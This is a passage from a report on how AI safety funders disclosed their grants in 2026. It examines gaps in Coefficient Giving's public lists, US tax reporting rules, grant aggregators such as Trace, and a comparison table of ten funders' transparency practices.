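Published totals can also fall. In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the GCR Opportunities total for 2025 dropped from $97.0 million to $85.0 million. Manifund's explanation is that Coefficient Giving seems to change the dates or categories of existing grants as well as add new ones. Moving a grant to another year would lower the combined total for 2025, but moving it to the AI fund's list would not. Because the lists change, a figure quoted from them may be impossible to check later without the date it was viewed and a saved copy.

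### Three announced grants

Manifund named three AI safety grants that Coefficient Giving had announced but that were missing from the public lists. The largest was $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that does rigorous alignment research. The others were more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $10 million for an institute that Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, was setting up to bring mathematicians into AI safety.

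Together they come to at least $240 million, about as much as all 75 grants on the AI fund's 2026 list. Adding them would raise the average grant from $3.2 million to $6.2 million. Most of Coefficient Giving's GCR grants above $20 million date from 2026, so a delay in publishing one or two entries now distorts the record far more than it used to.

None of the reasons for secrecy applies to grants that the funder has publicized itself. Coefficient Giving was also not waiting for Resolution to announce its grant first, since Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* gave the amount and terms in July. Tsimerman's institute was public by early September, when *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported its initial funding and its plan to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the Bay Area for a semester.

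A grant also takes time to go from a decision to a database entry. Coefficient Giving generally does not pay grants directly. It recommends them to an affiliate or outside partner, such as Good Ventures or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which does legal checks and formally approves them. More than 99% of recommended grants pass, according to Coefficient Giving's guidance for grantees, but the checks for a foreign non-profit commonly take 45 to 90 days. A commitment could therefore count towards the funder's totals months before anyone pays the money.

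This could easily account for Redwood and Tsimerman's institute. In September, Coefficient Giving described both decisions as recent, so entries appearing at the end of the year could still have been on schedule. It wrote only that staff had "recommended" the money for Redwood. A new institute may also need extra time, because Coefficient Giving can pay an organisation only once it legally exists and has a bank account.

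Resolution's missing entry is harder to explain. Coefficient Giving prefers grantees to wait for payment before discussing a grant publicly, and says it then emails them to confirm that the grant is public. If Resolution followed that order, it had received its first payment by July, and the entry had reached or passed Open Philanthropy's former three-month target. "A few months" barely covers this delay. Resolution may also have announced the grant before payment, since waiting is a preference rather than a strict rule.

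The grant could be complicated to list because Resolution is guaranteed only $108 million. The other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving could list the full $160 million, as it did in its own post, or list $108 million and add the rest if the conditions are met. An analyst adding up commitments would want the $160 million total, while someone estimating what Resolution can spend would want both figures.

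Stan's article on the funding wave put Redwood's grant at $36 million, about half of what Coefficient Giving announced. The $36 million could be one year's share of the new money or a different grant, and a published entry with the amount and award date would probably settle which. If any of the three grants is still missing in the spring of 2027, an ordinary delay of a few months will no longer be a good explanation.

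### Rebuilding a central record

The redesign attracted little argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. Coefficient Giving's announcement there explained the move from focus areas to funds but did not mention the grants database, and commenters mostly discussed whether the new name was too clunky or mathematical. Manifund made a more pointed criticism a year later. It had tried to use the lists, and it warned its readers that the lists understated the organisation's AI giving.

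By then outsiders had built their own combined records. The EA Grants Database, which appeared in February 2026, brings together data from the main effective altruism funders that publish their grants or totals. Its creator wanted it to be easy to maintain, so a script collects the data from the funders' own records in seconds.

Soon after the aggregator launched, a reader noticed that it showed no Coefficient Giving grants after September 2025, even though the farm animal welfare fund's own list had more recent ones. Another reader thought the smallest grants looked like errors in how the script read the data. The creator fixed both problems. Coefficient Giving had published the missing farm animal welfare grants, so its publication lag did not cause this gap, but someone who saw only the aggregator could not have known that.

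Manifund launched a larger aggregator, Trace, in August 2026. *Announcing Trace* explains that Trace's makers kept running into questions that were tedious to answer, such as how much an organisation had raised and when. It also lists five similar databases, none of which they found comprehensive enough. At launch, Trace tracked $2.8 billion in over 4,500 grants from more than 700 funders. By 1 November, it tracked $3.5 billion in more than 4,900 grants. The dollar total had grown by a quarter and the number of grants by less than a tenth, so large grants or large estimates must account for much of the increase.

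Trace draws on about two dozen sources, including funders' grant lists, American tax returns, an archived copy of the defunct FTX Future Fund's website, and recipients' announcements. Announcements like Resolution's are especially useful because they can reveal grants that a funder, such as Coefficient Giving, has not yet added to its list. Trace also uses data from Vipul Naik's older Donations List Website. Naik asked Trace's makers to warn users that he had not fully vetted that data.

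Manifund acknowledges two further weaknesses. AI does most of the sorting of grants by cause and may make mistakes, which matters because much of the disagreement between analysts already comes from what they count as AI safety. Trace also includes rough estimates, labelled as such, for funders that don't report their giving. For example, it estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has given $47 million since it began, but itemises only 9% of that. Manifund's bulletin gives the same $15 million estimate for the fund's 2025 giving as Trace, so it doesn't independently confirm the figure.

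Users can correct an entry, download the whole collection or inspect the code. Analysts can therefore change cause labels they disagree with and recalculate, or leave out estimates they distrust.

A combined record is becoming more useful as more of Coefficient Giving's money passes through other grantmakers. Resolution's grant includes a small budget for funding other researchers. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving handed its career grants programme to BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation, along with a grant to support it. Readers have to check the intermediaries' records to see who finally receives this money.

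## What other AI safety funders disclose in 2026

American foundations and charities must report their grants to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), so part of Coefficient Giving's record would have become public even if it had never published a grant. The value of a voluntary list depends on what those reports leave out and how late they appear.

### What American law requires

Private foundations typically get their money from one family or company. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF* require them to list every grant they paid during the year and, separately, every grant they approved but had not yet paid. Each grant's stated purpose must be more specific than "charitable" or "scientific", but "for fellowships" is enough.

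Public charities, which usually raise money from many donors, can report less. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule I (Form 990)* (2024) require them to name each American organisation they gave more than $5,000 that year, with the amount and a purpose (which can be as short as "general support"). For grants to individuals in the United States, they have to report only the type of help, the number of recipients and the total amount. A charity that supports hundreds of individual researchers could therefore obey the law without naming any of them.

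Neither kind of organisation has to explain why it chose a recipient.

The returns also appear late. A return for a calendar year is due on 15 May of the following year, and the IRS's *Annual exempt organization return* describes an automatic six-month extension for anyone who requests it. A grant made in January 2025 could therefore stay out of the public record until November 2026, whereas Coefficient Giving normally publishes its grants within a few months.

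Grants from donor-advised funds stay untraceable because the charity that manages the accounts has to report only the number of accounts and the total amounts paid into and out of them, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule D (Form 990)* (2024). Foundations can use these accounts too, and their own returns then show only the payment to the managing charity. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Independent Report on DAFs* estimates that private foundations gave at least $3.2 billion to national donor-advised funds in 2022.

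A donor can also give through a limited liability company, which is not subject to the transparency rules for tax-exempt organizations (Brakman Reiser, *Disruptive Philanthropy*). The recipient's public tax return may not name the donor either, because public charities can generally keep their donors' names private (IRS, *Is a tax-exempt organization required to disclose the names or addresses*).

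Moskovitz and Tuna give through several kinds of entity, so Coefficient Giving's lists contain information that no tax return would reveal, and nobody outside can confirm that the lists are complete. *Legacy Foundations Love Listing Out Their Grants. Billionaire Givers?* (Kavate, 2024) sorts billionaires by how much they disclose and puts Good Ventures in the most open group. Its second group is for donors who publish good lists but also give through companies or donor-advised funds, where readers have to trust the donor's account. The couple's giving as a whole seems to belong in the second group.

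### Ten funders compared

The table shows what ten funders disclosed as of 1 November 2026, mostly according to Manifund's bulletin. A dash marks a point the bulletin doesn't cover. "Through Trace" means Manifund's aggregator collects at least some of the funder's records and offers them as a spreadsheet.

| Funder | Recipients | Amounts | Purpose | Rationale | Publication lag | Downloadable data |
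|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | "Vast majority" | By grant | Summaries ended in mid-2025 | No longer routine | Typically a few months | Through Trace |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Yes | By grant | — | — | Five months from application deadline | Through Trace |
| EA Funds | Yes, except private grants | By grant | Project summary | Reports lapsed, new ones promised | Four months or more | Through Trace |
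| Manifund | Yes | By grant | Full proposal | Often | Proposals public before funding | Through Trace |
| Longview Philanthropy | Some | Mainly an overall total | — | — | — | Through Trace |
| Macroscopic | Some | Planned total and range of grant sizes | — | — | — | Through Trace |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Only for grants through Manifund | Only for grants through Manifund | Only for grants through Manifund | — | — | Mostly estimates |
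| Schmidt Sciences | Yes | Total for one group of projects | By project | — | Several months | Through Trace |
| Future of Life Institute | Yes | By grant | — | — | 6 to 19 months | Through Trace |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | No list | Total of more than $130 million | Broad areas | — | No list after five months | Other programmes only |

The Future of Life Institute published its 2025 grants in July 2026, two months after the ordinary tax deadline. It listed eight grants totalling $7.08 million, the largest of them $2.3 million to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. Such a list is easier to find and read than a tax return, but it can be nearly as slow to appear.

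Schmidt Sciences names its grantees but is less consistent about disclosing amounts. It said its first 27 AI safety projects received more than $10 million in total. It then added 21 projects without giving a total or an award date, so Manifund dated them from two universities' announcements in March 2026. Three more calls for proposals closed between May and August. Decisions on two were due in the summer, but Schmidt Sciences had announced no winners by 1 November.

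### Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds

Manifund gives experts called regrantors their own budgets, usually of $100,000 or more, and lets each one decide alone which grants to make. Regrantors often write a public comment explaining why they are funding a project. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants for the cycle that began in April 2025, with the date, amount, project and regrantor for each.

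It also quotes regrantors' comments on the eight projects that received the most money. Those projects had 25 backers, counting a regrantor once for each project they funded, and 19 of them have a comment on the page. The other six gave about $65,000 of the $1.1 million, so about 94% of the money came from backers who commented.

The comments range from simple praise to useful evidence. Gavin Leech put $97,000 into a feature film about AI and vouched for its makers' claim that their method costs less than a tenth as much as traditional production. Two regrantors who funded Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, mentioned possible conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such disclosures in 2017.

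Manifund avoids much of the vetting and negotiation that Karnofsky described in 2014 because a regrantor writes in their own name and doesn't need colleagues to agree. The stakes are also lower, since the 331 grants in the regranting programme average about $15,000. A frank paragraph may be enough to explain a grant of that size, but not one as large as Resolution's.

When Manifund introduced its 2025 regrantors, it claimed to give more detail per grant than any other AI safety grantmaker, which is plausible given the table. It also argued that publishing reasons helps the people it funds. It thought early comments from two regrantors had probably helped Timaeus, the research group that Open Philanthropy described in two sentences, raise more money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Karnofsky had worried that public judgments could make grantees look bad, but favourable judgments can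 save the next funder some work.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes recommendations, some of which can change before payment. On 30 September 2026 it announced $64.58 million for its main round. By 15 October the total had fallen about 2%, to $63.13 million across 115 grants. The fund had warned on the same page that details might change. It explained one withdrawal by saying it had learned of public statements by a grantee that it found objectionable. Analysts will have to check again later to find out what the fund paid, but the public learned about these grants quickly. Coefficient Giving's three large grants were still missing from its lists at that point.

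The fund also names the donors who finance the grants it recommends. In the 2026 round, its first for more than one donor, Jaan Tallinn is paying $34.10 million and Dustin Moskovitz $29.03 million. Adding up Moskovitz's AI safety giving now requires the fund's figures as well as Coefficient Giving's lists.

The published recommendations show less about how the fund reached them. Two of its twelve recommenders in 2026 were anonymous. Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that runs the process, said some applications its evaluators had wanted to fund did not go forward. The published list includes only successful applications, so it doesn't identify these.

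EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, made much the same change as Open Philanthropy. Its managers used to write payout reports explaining why they made grants. When EA Funds announced its public database, it praised those reports but said they came out too slowly and took time managers could spend evaluating grants. The database lists each grant's recipient, amount, fund and a project summary. The Long-Term Future Fund's last narrative report covers May 2023 to March 2024, according to Manifund.

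EA Funds also publishes a separate count of everything it has paid out, so outsiders can measure how much its database leaves out. The database lists 700 grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, worth $30.6 million, while the full count is 823 grants and $35.5 million. About 15% of the grants and 14% of the money are missing. Some of the missing grants may be private, and others may not have been added yet, since EA Funds was still adding grants from the first quarter of 2026 in the second half of October, when it added seven. Outsiders can't make the same comparison for Coefficient Giving, because its announced totals cover a different range of work than its grant lists.

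In August 2026 EA Funds closed the Long-Term Future Fund and opened the Transformative AI Fund, with a full-time head. EA Funds promises that the new fund will be "transparent by default". The fund will keep using the database and also publish quarterly reports that break down its giving and explain representative grants. When staff and a grantee agree that a project needs privacy, the fund will leave the grant out of the database but count it in the reports' totals, so readers can still see how much money they can't trace.

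The first quarterly report is due before the end of 2026. By 1 November the database contained no grants from the new fund, but it also had no third-quarter grants from any other EA fund, so this did not yet break a promise. The plan to explain representative grants has the same weakness as Open Philanthropy's 2016 policy, because staff choose the examples.

### Funders that itemise little

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund says it has made more than 150 grants since September 2023 but has published no list of them. In November 2026 its website was still a placeholder. Outsiders can see the grants it makes through Manifund, which were about 12% of its estimated giving in 2025. The fund has the equivalent of about one full-time employee, which might explain why it hasn't published a list, though a list needn't take much work. Kavate notes that the technology founder Jack Dorsey publishes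 his grants in a simple online spreadsheet.

Longview Philanthropy says it directed more than $75 million across all its causes in 2025. The only figure it publishes for a single fund is the number of organisations its Frontier AI Fund supported in its first nine months, which was 18. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors, some of whom may want privacy. That would be a better reason to withhold donors' names than to withhold what a pooled fund paid for.

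Lightcone Commons, which began organising grant rounds for several donors in July 2026, has become less open about its donors. Its launch post gave a tentative amount for each donor, including two anonymous ones. By November its website gave amounts for only two funds and no longer mentioned the anonymous donors. Lightcone Commons expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round. It had published no results by then, although one recipient, Manifold Markets, had announced that it received $275,000. The round also affects EA Funds' record, because the Long-Term Future Fund is spending most of its remaining money through the round.

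The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, is the largest of these cases. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, which includes AI model safety as well as defences against biological and cyber threats, and promised to share them publicly soon. According to Manifund, the foundation had not published a list by 1 November. It seems not to have published one by early December either.

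The Foundation has given only partial explanations. In June the grants were not yet final, and in August it described its AI resilience team as "still small". Some of the $130 million in work on biological or cyber defence may also need secrecy, but probably not all of it.

The OpenAI Foundation has been more open about other programmes. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) names all 163 non-profits that would share $50 million for community projects. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announces more than $125 million for the Foundation's health data programme, but gives "a few examples" of the recipients, not a full list.

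The OpenAI Foundation's tax returns will eventually fill some of the gap. The New York Times obtained the 2025 return and reported on it in early December 2026. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, puts the Foundation's 2025 giving at about $41 million, to more than 200 organisations. The Foundation had approved $1 billion in the eight months before the report. If the next return takes as long, an official list of the Foundation's 2026 grants may not be public until late 2027.

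### Whether disclosure has become a norm

AI safety funders commonly name their grant recipients and the amounts given. Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, EA Funds, Manifund and the Future of Life Institute do so for most of their grants, and Schmidt Sciences names recipients. But funding is growing fastest among funders that disclose less.

Manifund's estimates suggest that funders that generally itemise their grants supplied roughly 80% of the money in its table in 2025 and will supply about 58% in 2026. Manifund expects the 2026 total to be about $1.85 billion. Trace has some records from Longview and Macroscopic, and counting both as itemised raises the shares to 96% and 74%, but the drop is about the same. The forecasts are partly guesses, and Coefficient Giving's $1 billion includes work on other catastrophic risks. If the OpenAI Foundation published its AI resilience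 grants, the 2026 share would rise from 58% to about 72%.

These figures show what funders usually do, but disclosure is a norm only if funders also expect criticism or some other penalty for keeping quiet. There are signs that they do. Manifund's bulletin points out missing lists, and EA Funds asks readers to judge its new fund by its quarterly reports. Yet the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Longview both expect to give far more in 2026 than in 2025, so their limited disclosure doesn't seem to have put donors off.

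Far fewer funders publish reasons for their grants than publish names and amounts. Of the ten funders, only Manifund clearly publishes reasons as a regular practice, and EA Funds has promised to resume doing so for selected grants. Open Philanthropy and EA Funds both cut back on explanations because they took too much staff time. Funders can publish names and amounts from records they already keep for payment, but someone has to write a rationale for the public and check it.

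There is little evidence that any of these funders copied Open Philanthropy. Kavate found a grants database on the website of almost every major older foundation, so a new AI safety funder could have taken the idea from many places. But he added that many funders inspired by effective altruism publish their grants, as Good Ventures does. This could reflect Open Philanthropy's influence, but it could also reflect GiveWell's, or a movement whose donors expect to see evidence.

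The funders' explanations don't establish whether Open Philanthropy's database influenced theirs. EA Funds said its database would make it more accountable and show applicants what it funds. Manifund wanted to give grantees a public track record and help the field see which work attracts money. Neither credited Open Philanthropy. EA Funds' move from reports to a database closely resembles Open Philanthropy's change in 2016, but two organisations with overworked grantmakers could easily have reached the same solution independently. A statement from a designer of one of these databases that Open Philanthropy's was the model would be much better evidence than the resemblance.
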